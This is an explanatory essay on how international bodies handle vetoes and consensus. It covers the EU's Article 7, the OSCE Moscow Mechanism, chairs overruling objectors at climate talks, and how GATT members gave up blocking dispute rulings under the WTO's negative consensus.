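The European Union has a procedure with the same weakness, although its members are much closer politically and have courts to settle most of their disputes. Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union deals with governments that threaten the Union's basic values, such as democracy and the rule of law. It has a warning stage and a sanctions stage.

Four-fifths of the governments can issue a warning by declaring a "clear risk" of a serious breach, with the European Parliament's consent. Sanctions first require the heads of state or government to find unanimously that a "serious and persistent breach" exists. The Council of ministers can then suspend some of the state's rights, including its vote, by a qualified (weighted) majority of member states. The accused state does not vote at any stage. Abstentions do not prevent the unanimous finding, so a government that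 wants to shield the accused state must vote against it.

This arrangement closely resembles consensus minus one. Oddly, one friendly government can block the finding but not the penalty that follows from it.

The European Commission began the procedure against Poland in December 2017, mainly over political control of the courts. The European Parliament began it against Hungary in September 2018. Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister, had already promised to protect Poland, and Polish ministers promised the same to Hungary. Each government would have no vote in its own case but could block sanctions against the other, so sanctions became practically impossible.

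Some legal scholars argued that if the Union judged the two cases together, it could exclude both governments from voting, since neither could be impartial about a procedure it faced itself. Other lawyers thought the treaty's plain wording ruled this out, because it refers to "the Member State in question" in the singular, and the leaders never tried it.

The case against Poland ended without a finding in May 2024, when the Commission withdrew its proposal. A new coalition under Donald Tusk had taken office in December 2023 and promised to restore the courts' independence. Hungary lost Poland as its protector but gained a possible replacement in January 2024, when Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, promised never to support punishing it.

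By the end of 2025, more than seven years after the Hungarian case began, ministers had held repeated hearings but had not voted even on whether a clear risk existed. Many governments were reluctant to judge a fellow government whose vote they needed on other questions, and a failed vote would have looked like an acquittal. Shielding does not fully explain the delay, since neither Poland nor Slovakia alone could have prevented a four-fifths majority.

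The EU had more success by attaching conditions to money. A 2020 regulation lets the Council suspend payments by qualified majority when breaches of the rule of law put the EU budget at risk. In December 2022 the Council froze about €6.3 billion intended for Hungary. No single ally of Hungary could block the decision, but it covered only misconduct that threatened EU funds and was not a general finding that Hungary had broken the EU's values.

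### The Moscow Mechanism

The OSCE has a procedure, slightly older than consensus minus one, for examining a state without that state's consent. Members agreed on it in Moscow in October 1991. A minority of members can start it, and it covers the "human dimension", the OSCE's term for human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

A government can ask another to invite a mission of up to three experts. If the second government does not do so within ten days, the first can have a mission set up anyway with the support of at least five other members. When it sees a particularly serious threat to human rights commitments, it can skip the request with the support of at least nine others. Six governments are therefore enough in an ordinary case and ten in an urgent one.

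When states request a mission that the accused state opposes, they choose one expert from a standing list. The accused state may choose a second, and those two choose a third. If the accused state refuses to take part, the first expert works alone. The accused state can keep the experts out of its territory but cannot stop them from writing a report. Friesendorf and Wolff counted only ten uses in the first three decades.

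In March 2022, 45 members invoked the mechanism over the war in Ukraine. Because the suspected crimes had taken place on its territory, Ukraine issued the invitation, and the others did not need Russia's agreement. Russia refused to cooperate with the experts. Their report of 13 April found a pattern of violations of the laws of war by Russian forces, along with evidence of killings and torture, according to PISM.

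Ukraine, one of the warring parties, had chosen those experts, which Russia could reasonably object to. PISM nevertheless considered accusations of bias unfounded because the experts had examined the conduct of both sides. Russia's diplomats also called the OSCE's human rights mechanisms "outdated and redundant for the most part".

Further missions reported on the war in July 2022, on the deportation of Ukrainian children in May 2023, on the detention of civilians in April 2024 and on the treatment of prisoners of war in September 2025. In a separate case in July 2022, thirty-eight states used the urgent procedure over repression inside Russia. Russia appointed nobody, and the German jurist Angelika Nussberger wrote the report alone.

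The OSCE took no formal action on any of these reports, because adopting one would have required consensus. Governments quoted them in debates and diplomatic statements. The European Court of Human Rights also used Moscow Mechanism reports among its evidence when it ruled against Russia in July 2025, giving the experts' work a legal effect that the OSCE could not.

The mechanism thus stops the accused state and its allies from vetoing fact-finding. The experts also draw legal conclusions, which CCAMLR's members never obtained about the *Palmer*. However, they have only a few weeks to write, and when the accused state keeps them out they must rely on witnesses, documents and other people's investigations. This worked fairly well for a war with many refugees and much video, but it would work much worse for a secret that only the accused government and its employees knew.

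### Declaring consensus over an objection

A chair can also simply announce that consensus exists while a delegation is objecting. Two environmental treaties supply the best-known examples.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1995 Russia admitted it would miss the deadline for ending its use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the most important of these chemicals. In Vienna that December, the parties drafted a decision that linked international aid to Russia's progress and limited its exports of these chemicals mainly to other former Soviet states. Russia objected, particularly to the trade limits. The chair still treated the decision as adopted by consensus, and the meeting recorded Russia's dissent.

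The decision held, and Russia accepted the money, sent in more data and ended CFC production in 2000. The parties' rules of procedure strengthened the chair's position, because they allowed decisions on substance to pass by a two-thirds vote if the parties could not reach consensus. Russia would have lost such a vote, so it had little to gain by insisting on one, and it also needed the aid. The case is therefore better evidence for combining the option of a majority vote with financial help than for a chair's power to overrule an objector.

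The parties to the UN climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule for substantive decisions, so they work by consensus by default. When Bolivia rejected a package of agreements on emissions, forests and climate finance as far too weak in Cancún in December 2010, the chair could not call a vote. Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, replied that consensus did not mean unanimity and did not give one delegation a veto. She noted Bolivia's objection for the record and declared the agreements adopted, to loud applause. Bolivia called this a violation of the rules and threatened to go to the International Court of Justice, but never brought a case.

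Espinosa's reading is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of consensus. It survived because nearly everyone else wanted the package and because Bolivia, a small country objecting alone, could do little about it. A year earlier in Copenhagen, a handful of states objected to another climate accord. The chair did not overrule them, and the conference only "took note" of the text.

Overruling Russia had more serious consequences. At the climate conference in Doha in December 2012, the Qatari president gavelled through a package while Russia, supported by Belarus and Ukraine, was trying to object. The decision stood, but in June 2013 the three countries refused to approve the agenda of one of the convention's main working bodies until the parties discussed how they took decisions, and the body did no work for the entire two-week session.

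An OSCE chair would find this even harder. The climate parties had not defined "consensus", which gave Espinosa some discretion, but the OSCE's definition gives a chair none. Any member could also punish the chair's country by vetoing the next budget or the next chair.

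## Why did trading states give up the right to block rulings against them?

The OSCE's members have kept their vetoes, but the members of the GATT gave theirs up in trade disputes after almost fifty years in which each could block a ruling against itself. They did so even though most governments that lost a case under the old system had changed the offending policy anyway.

### A veto at every stage

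A GATT member could complain when another member's trade policy deprived it of benefits due under the agreement. Usually it argued that the policy broke a rule. It could also bring a "non-violation" complaint against a legal measure, such as a new subsidy, if the measure cancelled out a tariff cut the other government had promised.

The two governments talked first. If that failed, the complainant could ask for a panel, normally of three independent experts, who heard both sides and wrote a report. The GATT Council, which acted for all the members, then decided whether to adopt the report. If the losing government did nothing, the members could authorise the complainant to retaliate by withdrawing trade concessions.

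Under GATT, the respondent (the accused state in a trade dispute) could block a case at several stages. Setting up a panel and adopting its report both required a consensus that included the disputing parties, according to *Review of the Effectiveness of Trade Dispute Settlement Under the GATT* (Tuthill, Guth and colleagues, 1985), a report for the US Senate. Retaliation also required consensus, and the members authorised it only once in GATT's history.

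A respondent could also negotiate over who sat on the panel and what the panel could examine. When Nicaragua challenged the American trade embargo of 1985, the panel's terms of reference kept it from examining the national security exception that the United States relied on. The panel made no recommendation about the embargo, and the members never adopted its report.

### Why most losers complied anyway

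*A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases* (Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa, 1993) provides the best evidence on how this worked, tracing all 207 identifiable complaints from 1948 to 1989. Of these, 88 led to a ruling, and 68 of the rulings found a violation. What happened next is known in 67 cases, and in 60 of them the complainant got a positive outcome. The respondent removed the measure because of the ruling in 37 cases, removed it for other reasons in eight, and made a significant partial correction in 15.

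They also counted complaints that respondents had settled or conceded, and nine that complainants had abandoned although they looked valid. On this wider measure, 123 of 139 valid complaints succeeded, or 88%. This leaves out another 18 cases that complainants gave up after deadlock or pressure, and the researchers could not tell whether those were valid. Even if all 18 were, the success rate would still have been about 78%.

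Careful selection of cases explains part of this record. According to Hudec and colleagues, the people who ran the early GATT knew that the young system needed successes, so they avoided cases they could not win. The high success rate is therefore weak evidence of how a government would have reacted to a ruling against a policy it was determined to keep.

Many respondents also preferred to settle, and in 64 of the 207 cases they settled or conceded before any ruling. Others may have found it convenient to lose, because a minister who wants to drop a trade barrier but fears the farmers or manufacturers who support it can blame the GATT. In 17 cases the members never acted on a panel's report, usually because the two sides had settled after receiving it, so an unadopted report could still be useful.

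Governments often accepted rulings against them, even when this was painful. *U.S. Blocks Adoption of Panel Ruling Against Its Trade Law* (Raghavan, 1989) describes a Council meeting on 22 June 1989 at which Norway accepted a ruling against its restrictions on apples and pears, although opponents had collected more than 200,000 signatures against adoption. The European Community (EC), which represented its member states in trade matters, accepted two rulings on apples, and the United States accepted one against its sugar quotas. All three also brought complaints of their own, so they had some interest in preserving the practice of accepting defeat.

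The record before 1980 was still less tidy than the statistics suggest. In four linked tax cases, the United States, France, Belgium and the Netherlands each blocked an adverse report for four years. The United States then changed its law but left much of the problem in place, which Hudec and colleagues count as a partial success. The three European governments blocked their reports until they got the Council to overrule the panel, so their cases count as "no violation" rather than as failures.

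### The decline in the 1980s

The success rate fell sharply in the last decade that Hudec and colleagues studied. "Valid complaints" here are the 139 described above.

| Period | Complaints | Positive outcomes after a ruling of violation | Positive outcomes in all valid complaints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1948–1959 | 53 | 15 of 15 | 37 of 38 (97%) |
| 1960s | 7 | 5 of 5 | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| 1970s | 32 | 7 of 7 | 18 of 19 (95%) |
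| 1980s | 115 | 33 of 40 (83%) | 61 of 75 (81%) |

Hudec and colleagues suggest that the system's problems came partly from its success. As governments came to trust it, they used it more and began to challenge policies that had strong domestic political support. Panels also ruled more clearly. They found a violation in 85% of their rulings in the 1980s, up from 68% before, including in sensitive cases where earlier panels would probably have written something vague. Meanwhile, domestic pressure was making some of the leading governments more willing to use economic force. Hudec and colleagues offered these explanations as hypotheses.

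The veto did not cause all of the decline. In seven of the fourteen failures in the 1980s, the complainant abandoned the case before any ruling. Each case concerned a trade restriction that a stronger government had imposed to extract a concession, such as a limit on exports or better access to a market. Automatic adoption of rulings would not have directly helped a government that had already dropped its case, though it might have encouraged some to persist.

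Blocking grew worse after the study ended. *GATT disputes*, the WTO's 2018 history of the whole period to 1995, counts 136 reports, of which the members adopted 96. From 1990 to 1995 they adopted only 11 of 27. Respondents blocked 28 of the 40 unadopted reports, and nine never came up for adoption. (The WTO's online database now lists 41 unadopted reports, which does not quite fit its own total of 136.) The EC was the respondent in 19 of the unadopted reports and only 16 of the adopted ones, while the United States was the respondent in 13 unadopted reports and 27 adopted ones.

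### Who blocked, and when

The best-known blocked report of the period concerned Section 337, an American law against imports that infringe patents. The EC complained that the law put foreign goods through a different and harsher procedure than American goods, and a panel agreed. Raghavan (1989) reported in *U.S. Again Blocks Panel Report on Section 337 Proceedings* that on 10 May 1989 the United States blocked adoption for the fourth Council meeting in a row, raising legal objections the panel had already rejected. Japan and Canada joined the EC in criticising the block.

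At the June meeting the United States blocked the report a fifth time, this time for a different reason. Rufus Yerxa, the American delegate, said that allowing adoption would be hypocritical when the administration was in no position to carry out the ruling. The EC appreciated the honesty, but called it contradictory for Washington to ask others to follow procedures it would not follow itself. The members eventually adopted the report, according to the WTO's *Reports* list. Hudec and colleagues still class the case as a failure, because adoption did not lead to a change in the law.

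A losing complainant could block a report too. At the same June meeting Canada, which had lost a case against Japan over timber tariffs, objected that the panel's legal reasoning was doubtful and damaging. Australia and New Zealand were among those who agreed. A GATT spokesman thought the report might never pass, but it eventually did.

Chang (2009), in *The Evolution and Utilization of the GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement Mechanism*, formally models these choices. In the model, a losing government's incentive to block a ruling depends on how legally controversial the ruling is. This makes sense because a government can claim to be defending the law when it rejects a debatable ruling, but looks like a cheat when it rejects an obviously correct one. Chang uses the idea to explain why blocking surged in the 1980s, when panels were deciding harder questions, and why governments appealed so often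 once the WTO let them appeal rulings but not block them.

Chang's model also covers the decision to file a complaint. Each side knows something the other doesn't about how a panel is likely to rule, and a complainant weighs the political harm of suing against what it stands to gain. That balance affects how many cases governments file and how many they later withdraw.

The timber case fits the model well, since even governments outside the dispute disliked the reasoning. Section 337 fits it less well, because by June the United States was no longer mainly arguing that the panel had made a mistake. Its problem was Congress, which better legal reasoning would not have solved.

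### Section 301 and American pressure

The United States complained about the veto more than anyone, though it also used it. It had brought 40% of all complaints since 1961, by Hudec's separate count, and had sued the EC 17 times while the EC sued it eight times. Four cases from the early 1980s, on pasta, canned fruit, citrus and value-added tax, caused particular resentment. The United States won all four before a panel, but the EC delayed adoption of the rulings for long periods.

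American companies added to the pressure. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets them petition their government about foreign trade practices, and the government can then take the matter to international dispute settlement or impose sanctions itself. Tuthill and colleagues found that eleven American cases had started as such petitions by 1985, and that these made up a substantial share of the cases still unresolved. When a report in one of these cases was blocked, the industry that had petitioned was left asking why its government did not retaliate.

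In the late 1980s the United States increasingly acted unilaterally, putting trade restrictions on Japan in a dispute over semiconductors, on Brazil over pharmaceuticals and on the EC over hormones in beef. All three complained to the GATT and then abandoned their complaints. In 1988 Congress passed the Omnibus Trade Act, which encouraged American officials to use unilateral measures more widely. *The Creation of the Multilateral Trade Court* (Elsig and Eckhardt, 2015), a study based on archives and interviews with the negotiators, quotes an EC negotiator who recalled that the Act "became an obsession with people".

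Washington defended acting alone by arguing that the GATT was too weak to protect American rights. This gave other governments a reason to strengthen it. They were going to face American demands in any case, and a ruling from independent experts was better than letting American officials decide whether their policies were fair. If rulings became automatic, the United States would also lose its best excuse.

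### The bargain

The Uruguay Round of trade negotiations opened in 1986 with only a vague promise to "improve and strengthen" dispute settlement. When talks on the subject began the following year, the United States asked for faster procedures and binding arbitration. The EC wanted only minor changes. South Korea, which was facing several complaints, favoured mediation and arbitration that a respondent could refuse.

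In April 1989 the members agreed provisionally that a complainant had a right to a panel. This removed the respondent's first veto but left the other two. The limits of the reform became obvious when the United States blocked the Section 337 report twice in the next ten weeks.

Governments hesitated to go further because panels made mistakes. Under the old rule a government could block a badly reasoned report, but if adoption became automatic, one panel's error would bind it. In 1990 and 1991 the negotiators therefore worked on two checks that could replace the veto. One was an interim report, on which both sides could comment before the panel finished. The other was a standing tribunal to review panels' legal reasoning, which Canada had proposed in December 1989 and which became the Appellate Body.

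The right to appeal replaced the right to block. A government that thought a panel had misread the law could now take its argument to other judges, but it could no longer block a ruling it found politically awkward. The American negotiators were lukewarm about appeals because they expected to win most of their cases and did not want to give losers more time. They wanted appeals only in extraordinary cases, with strict deadlines throughout the process.

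The negotiators had settled the main points by 1992, and the new rules took effect with the WTO in 1995. They applied negative consensus to setting up panels, adopting reports and authorising retaliation, so the respondent lost its veto over all three. In return, members promised not to retaliate on their own judgement. South Korea had tried to soften the rules by asking that the time allowed for compliance depend on political, economic and social factors. Elsig and Eckhardt point out that it was then having trouble carrying out three rulings on beef.

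### Why the European Community changed its mind

This could not have happened without the EC, which had more to fear from binding rulings than anyone else. In the 1980s it won only 8% of the cases brought against it that reached a ruling, while the United States won 33% of those brought against it. Complaints against the EC most often targeted its farm policy. For years it had opposed frequent litigation and filed some complaints mainly to discourage others from suing.

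Elsig and Eckhardt trace the change to a case the EC lost. In the early 1960s the EC had agreed to abolish its tariffs on oilseeds, such as soybeans and sunflower seeds. It later subsidised its own growers so heavily that American exports fell by about a billion dollars a year, by some estimates. The United States complained in 1988, partly on non-violation grounds. The EC took more than a year to agree on the panel's members and terms of reference, and then lost in December 1989. It accepted the report but did not comply, and later blocked a second report on its failure to comply.

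Pierre Pescatore, a former judge of the European Court of Justice, was one of the panellists. According to an EC negotiator, he thought the EC's defence "wrong and ridiculous" and afterwards met the president of the European Commission and other senior officials. Until then, trade and agriculture officials had handled disputes without the Commission's own lawyers. The Commission then put its Legal Service in charge of litigation, and the head of the new litigation group joined the negotiations in Geneva, despite some resistance from colleagues.

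The EC's results then improved. A negotiator recalled victories over American policy in a procurement case and the first tuna case, which reassured officials that the EC "could hold its own in the legal game". The EC became an enthusiastic supporter of the Appellate Body and, near the end of the talks, accepted automatic adoption of rulings. It insisted on one exception for non-violation complaints, because farm subsidies were vulnerable to them. The negotiators made rulings on those complaints less binding and put more weight on a settlement.

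Those victories also suggest a simpler motive for the EC to want the veto gone, which is that the veto was beginning to hurt it as it had hurt the United States. WTO records show that the members never adopted the tuna report or the report on an American purchase of a sonar mapping system, which is probably the procurement case the negotiator had in mind.

### Learning or power?

Negotiators cannot know how a new court will treat their country, so they judge by their own recent cases, which Elsig and Eckhardt call "experiential learning". The Americans had won 94% of the cases they took to a ruling in the 1980s, and their chief negotiator expected the United States to be mostly a complainant. The Europeans usually lost at first, and they changed position as their record and their legal advice improved.

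Other scholars focus on the United States. Some argue that its negotiators wanted to restrain Congress, since binding rulings would make protectionist laws harder to keep. Others think the United States wanted to make the system more legitimate, or simply wanted a strong way to enforce rules that suited it. Elsig and Eckhardt reject the argument about Congress because the American position did not change after the 1988 Act, when negotiators would have had most reason to restrain Congress. They also think experience with actual cases mattered at least as much as confidence in the new rules.

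Their account explains the European change better than its rivals do, because those hardly consider Europe. It is less convincing as an alternative to explanations based on American power, since they acknowledge that the threat of unilateral sanctions softened many governments' opposition to automatic rulings. Most of the interviews also took place fifteen or more years after the events, when the participants knew how the system had turned out, and people tend to remember their own side as having learned something. Most likely, American pressure made everyone uncomfortable with the old arrangement, and the EC could tolerate the replacement because it had gained confidence in its lawyers.

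Giving up the veto may also have seemed a small loss to the United States, which was used to ignoring some of the rulings against it. In the 1980s it complied with only 60% of them, compared with 92% for the EC.

Neither side could be sure what it was agreeing to. An American negotiator remembered that "no one had any idea what would happen" once a panel had reported. Almost all the negotiators wrongly expected governments to use the Appellate Body only rarely.

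## How does negative consensus make a WTO ruling nearly automatic?

Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (DSU), all members meet as the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB). The DSB still makes most of its decisions by consensus, so one objection from a member present blocks them. The DSU reverses this default for four decisions, which go ahead unless there is a consensus against them. These four cover the whole course of a complaint, from the creation of a panel to retaliation.

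| Decision | Article | It passes unless | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set up a panel | 6.1 | "the DSB decides by consensus not to establish a panel" | The second meeting with the request on the agenda |
| Adopt a panel's report | 16.4 | "the DSB decides by consensus not to adopt the report" | 60 days after members receive the report |
| Adopt an appeal report | 17.14 | "the DSB decides by consensus not to adopt the Appellate Body report" | 30 days after members receive the report |
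| Authorise retaliation | 22.6 | "the DSB decides by consensus to reject the request" | 30 days after the time for compliance runs out |

Article 16.4 also suspends adoption while either side appeals, an exception that later let losing governments block rulings again.

The state that won the case can get the report adopted on its own, and it has a strong incentive to do so. Its delegate only has to attend the meeting and object to dropping the report. Even if both sides disliked the report, any other government that approved of it could secure its adoption in the same way.

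WTO members are not known to have rejected any report this way. Jackson's *WTO constitutional problems*, a review of the system's first three years, already described adoption as "virtually automatic".

The old veto survives for one unusual type of complaint, which concerns a "situation" rather than a measure taken by another government. For these complaints, the DSU's procedures apply only until the panel has circulated its report. The provisional rules of April 1989 then govern adoption, so the losing party can still block it.

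### One free objection

A dispute begins when one government asks another for consultations. The respondent has ten days to reply and 30 days to start talking. If 60 days pass without a settlement, the complainant can ask the DSB for a panel.

The respondent can block the first request for a panel because ordinary consensus applies at that meeting. At the next meeting, the panel is created unless there is a consensus against it. China's complaint about Indian solar incentives and import tariffs followed this course in 2026. According to SolarQuarter's *WTO Establishes Panel to Review India's Solar Incentives and Import Tariffs Following China's Complaint* (2026), India blocked the first request on 22 May, but this only delayed the panel until 23 June, when the DSB set it up.

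China had followed the same process against India earlier in the year in DS642, a dispute over the car and renewable energy industries. India argued that its incentive schemes complied with WTO rules and had no noticeable effect on China's trade. The DSB set up a panel anyway on 24 February, at China's second request, as Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*.

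At the same meeting, China was the respondent in another case and used its own one-time objection to block a panel. The European Union had requested the panel to examine the power of Chinese courts to set worldwide licence terms for patents that technical standards depend on. China replied that the subject was too complex. The EU had opened the dispute in January 2025 and held talks in April, so its own decision to wait had delayed the case far longer than China's objection would.

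The United States is using the same objection against Brazil in DS646. Brazil's request for consultations reached WTO members on 30 July (Raja, 2026, *Brazil initiates dispute over additional duties imposed by US*). The complaint concerns two extra American duties on Brazilian goods, of 25% and 12.5%, both with exemptions. The United States imposed them after investigations under Section 301, the law it had used aggressively in the 1980s. The two governments talked on 25 September without result, and Brazil asked for a panel on 24 November.

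The United States objected, saying the investigations dealt with long-standing concerns about Brazilian policies. The DSB noted both statements and left Brazil free to ask again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Brazil therefore had no panel in early December, but it will get one at the next meeting where it repeats the request, unless it changes its mind. It can have a meeting called for this purpose within 15 days.

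The panel will decide whether Brazil has a good case, without the DSB considering the question first. Brazil alleges breaches of the GATT and the DSU. Article 23 of the DSU forbids members to decide on their own that another member has broken the rules. *Can Brazil's WTO Complaint on the Section 301 Tariffs Avoid Being Undermined* (2026), a post on a trade law blog, expresses doubt that the DSU claims will succeed.

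### Who writes the ruling

Since the DSB cannot in practice refuse a report, the substance of a ruling comes entirely from the people who heard the case. Members that object to a report can submit written reasons at least ten days before the meeting and put their views on record. The DSB then adopts the panel's report as written, or with whatever changes the Appellate Body made.

Under the DSU, a panel has three members unless both sides agree to five. No panel had five members between 1995 and mid-2020, according to *Informing WTO Reform* (Hoekman, Mavroidis and Saluste, 2020), which uses data on every dispute in that period. Panellists may be officials or private individuals. Typical qualifications include having sat on an earlier panel, argued a case, taught trade law or held a senior post in trade policy. Many are diplomats from member governments' missions to the WTO, but they serve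 in a personal capacity and governments may not instruct them.

Citizens of the disputing states and of third parties (members that have joined the case to present their views) cannot serve on a panel unless both sides agree. This tends to exclude people from the largest trading powers, which take part in so many disputes. Of 939 appointments in the data, 76 went to New Zealanders, 72 to Swiss citizens and 16 to Americans.

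The WTO's secretariat proposes panelists, and the parties are supposed to refuse them only for "compelling reasons", but in practice they refuse routinely. Under the GATT, a respondent could hold up a case this way, as the European Community did over oilseeds. The DSU prevents this with a time limit. If the parties have not agreed within 20 days, either one can ask the Director-General, who heads the secretariat, to choose. The Director-General consults both sides but does not need their consent, and has ten days to appoint the panelists.

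Hoekman and colleagues found that the Director-General had made appointments to 219 of 313 panels, or 70%. Complainants won 64.7% of their claims before those panels, but only 52.2% before panels the parties had agreed on. The Director-General might choose panelists who are more sympathetic to complainants, but the cases may also differ. A respondent with a weak defence has more reason to delay the selection, so its case would go to the Director-General more often. The researchers could not separate these explanations with their data and call for further work.

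They also doubt how expert some panellists are. Two-thirds of the 357 people who had served on panels had done so only once or twice, and the WTO publishes little about their qualifications. They also suspect that secretariat staff, whose formal role is to assist, take an active part in preparing reports. Both concerns matter more now that governments cannot block a badly reasoned report.

Panels also have to establish the facts. A panel may request information from anyone, and a member "should respond promptly and fully", but the DSU sets no penalty for refusing. Trade disputes often concern laws, tariffs and subsidy schemes that governments have published, so a respondent has less to hide than Russia had with the tracking data of the *Palmer*. Negative consensus would not have produced that data, but it would have let an independent panel rule on the available evidence.

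### When both sides want to wait

The winner can stop the loser from blocking a report, but nobody is likely to force adoption if the winner has agreed to a delay. China and Türkiye showed this in DS629, a dispute over Turkish restrictions on Chinese cars.

The early stages went much as the DSU intends. *Türkiye — Measures Concerning Electric Vehicles and Other Types of Vehicles from China*, a case history from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (SUFE), records that the DSB put off China's first request for a panel in January 2025 and granted the second four weeks later. In April China asked the Director-General to complete the panel, which took eight days. When the chair resigned in July, China again turned to the Director-General, who acted within two weeks.

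The panel's report, published on 28 July 2026, found that Türkiye's additional 40% duty on Chinese electric vehicles broke several WTO agreements, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye disputes WTO panel findings on auto import measures*. The newspaper attributed this finding to the DSB, which had not yet considered the report. Türkiye's trade ministry correctly insisted that the report was not a final ruling.

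Under Article 16.4, the DSB should have adopted the report by 26 September unless one side appealed. In mid-September the ministry said it was considering extending the appeal period by mutual agreement (Anadolu Ajansı, *Ticaret Bakanlığından DTÖ'nün otomotiv sektörüne yönelik düzenlemelere dair panel raporuna ilişkin açıklama*). At the DSB's meeting on 24 November, the two governments again asked for more time, until 17 December, to keep looking for a settlement. The WTO reported that the other members agreed.

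China probably waited because a deal might lower duties sooner than litigation would, and because pressing for adoption could have provoked an appeal. Other members had no strong reason to object, since a settlement acceptable to both sides is the preferred outcome under the DSU. For now, though, the finding has no legal effect, and Türkiye's compliance period has not begun.

### Thirty years of disputes

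According to Jackson, governments had brought 120 cases to the new system by the end of March 1998, about three times the GATT's rate. *WTO Dispute Settlement* (2026), a presentation by WITA, an American trade association, counts 631 requests for consultations from 1995 to the end of 2024. These led to 376 panels and 297 panel reports. The DSB had to adopt each report unless a party appealed or the parties reached an agreement. In the GATT's last years, most reports had gone unadopted.

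Members bring far fewer new cases than in the late 1990s, when they brought about 40 a year. They brought 13 in 2025, up from ten in 2024, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026).

Hoekman and colleagues found that panels accepted roughly two-thirds of complainants' claims. The share of reports that find at least one violation will be higher, because a dispute usually contains several claims and only one has to succeed. The researchers interpret the results as a sign that governments mostly litigate cases they expect to win, so the success rate is a poor measure of how often governments break the rules.

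Automatic decisions have not made the system fast. The averages below run to the middle of 2020.

| Stage | Time in the DSU | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From request for consultations to creation of a panel | 2 months before a complainant may ask | 5.4 months |
| From creation of a panel to its report | At most 9 months | 17.1 months |
| Appeal | 2 to 3 months | 4.3 months |
| Time to comply, where the parties agree on it | No fixed limit | 9.7 months |
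| Time to comply, where an arbitrator sets it | 15 months as a guideline | 11.5 months |
| Panel on whether the loser has complied | 3 months | 13.2 months |

The DS629 panel took a typical 17 months from its creation to its report. For a case that goes through an appeal and an arbitrator, the averages add up to a little over three years from the first request to the end of the compliance period. A further panel on whether the loser has complied would add another year. These averages come from partly different sets of cases, so the total is only a rough guide.

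The delay benefits the losing government because WTO remedies apply only to the future. Panels do not suggest compensation for trade already lost. A government can keep an illegal tariff in place for three years, remove it on the last permitted day and owe nothing.

### Adoption is not compliance

Once the DSB has adopted a report, the losing state has 30 days to announce what it intends to do. If it cannot comply at once, it gets a "reasonable period of time". It can propose a period, but the DSB must approve it by ordinary consensus, so the complainant can block it. If the parties cannot agree on a period either, an arbitrator sets one, so neither side can hold up the process by refusing to agree.

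No procedure can make a losing government change its law, however. An unresolved ruling stays on the DSB's agenda, and the losing state must keep submitting written progress reports. At the meeting on 24 November 2026, the United States was still reporting on DS184, an anti-dumping case that Japan had won in 2001. The United States could not block the finding against it, but the dispute was still unresolved 25 years later.

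Evidence on how often losing governments comply is weaker for the WTO than for the GATT, where Hudec and colleagues traced the outcome of nearly every ruling. Jackson saw a "general spirit of compliance" in the WTO's early years and knew of no clear exception by March 1998, although governments sometimes disagreed about what counted as complying. He relied largely on officials' statements that they intended to comply, and few cases had run their full course by then. Hoekman and colleagues obtained data on whether governments had carried out the rulings in some of the disputes they studied, but did not analyse it because another researcher was still updating it. Their success rates measure what panels decided, not whether any government changed its policy afterwards.

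Compliance is also hard to interpret. For example, the United States won a case over the high fees charged by Telmex, the owner of Mexico's telephone network, and Mexico did not appeal. Its government may have wanted Telmex to lower its prices all along, and could now blame the WTO. If so, counting the case as evidence that rulings change behaviour would overstate their influence.

### What retaliation can do for a small state

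If the losing state has not complied by its deadline, it and the complainant negotiate compensation, which is voluntary. If they have not agreed after 20 days, the complainant can ask the DSB for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the losing state's goods. Negative consensus applies to this request too. The losing state can challenge the proposed amount of retaliation before an arbitrator, normally the original panel, but it cannot appeal the arbitrator's decision or block the authorisation that follows.

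The amount of retaliation must match the harm the complainant has suffered, so a small economy can put little pressure on a large one. If an illegal tariff costs a small country $50 million a year in exports, that country may restrict about $50 million of the offender's trade. For an offender that exports $2 trillion of goods a year, this is 0.0025% of the total, and few of its exporters will notice. Meanwhile, the small country's own consumers and manufacturers pay more for the imports it has taxed. A large complainant can exert much more pressure, because the harm it suffers is often greater and it can choose products whose makers have political influence.

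The DSU gives smaller states some help with retaliation. A complainant should first retaliate in the sector where the violation occurred, but if that would be impracticable or ineffective, it can choose another sector or, in serious cases, another WTO agreement. For example, a country that exports fruit and imports machinery could stop protecting some of the offender's patents or copyrights instead of taxing machines its factories need. The arbitrator still limits the value of the retaliation to the harm suffered.

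The dispute over European banana imports shows that a ruling can be hard to enforce even when the losing party cannot block it. The panel and the Appellate Body both ruled against the EU's rules, which favoured bananas from African, Caribbean and Pacific countries, and the EU could not stop the DSB from adopting the rulings. When the EU failed to comply, Ecuador received permission to retaliate. But the EU was one of Ecuador's most lucrative markets, and Hoekman and colleagues judged that retaliation would be costly for Ecuador and unlikely to affect the EU. The case was the third challenge to the European banana rules before a GATT or WTO panel, and the conflict lasted more than twenty years until the EU changed the rules in 2011. Ecuador never received compensation for its lost exports.

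On paper, a losing state must comply, and retaliation is only a temporary measure until it does. Some conclude that in practice a rich government can keep breaking the rule for as long as it is willing to put up with the retaliation, which does the least harm when the complainant is small.

Small states have still gained something by suing. Costa Rica challenged American import quotas on cotton underwear in the system's first years and won before both the panel and the Appellate Body, which Jackson called "quite an eye-opener". But in a quarter of a century, states classed as least developed made only one of the 623 complaints in Hoekman and colleagues' data, and never asked for a panel.

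## How did blocking return to the WTO, and can it be stopped?

Negative consensus secures a ruling only if the DSB gets to consider it. Under Article 16.4, once either party appeals, the DSB cannot take up the panel's report until the appeal is over. The DSB appoints the Appellate Body's members by ordinary consensus, so any one government can block appointments until the body has no members. Any government that then loses before a panel can keep the report from the DSB by filing an appeal that never ends, which trade lawyers call an appeal into the void.

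A complainant that wins has no remedy under the DSU if the panel report is not adopted. The loser has no deadline for complying, the complainant cannot get permission to retaliate, and the loser owes nothing for the years of delay.

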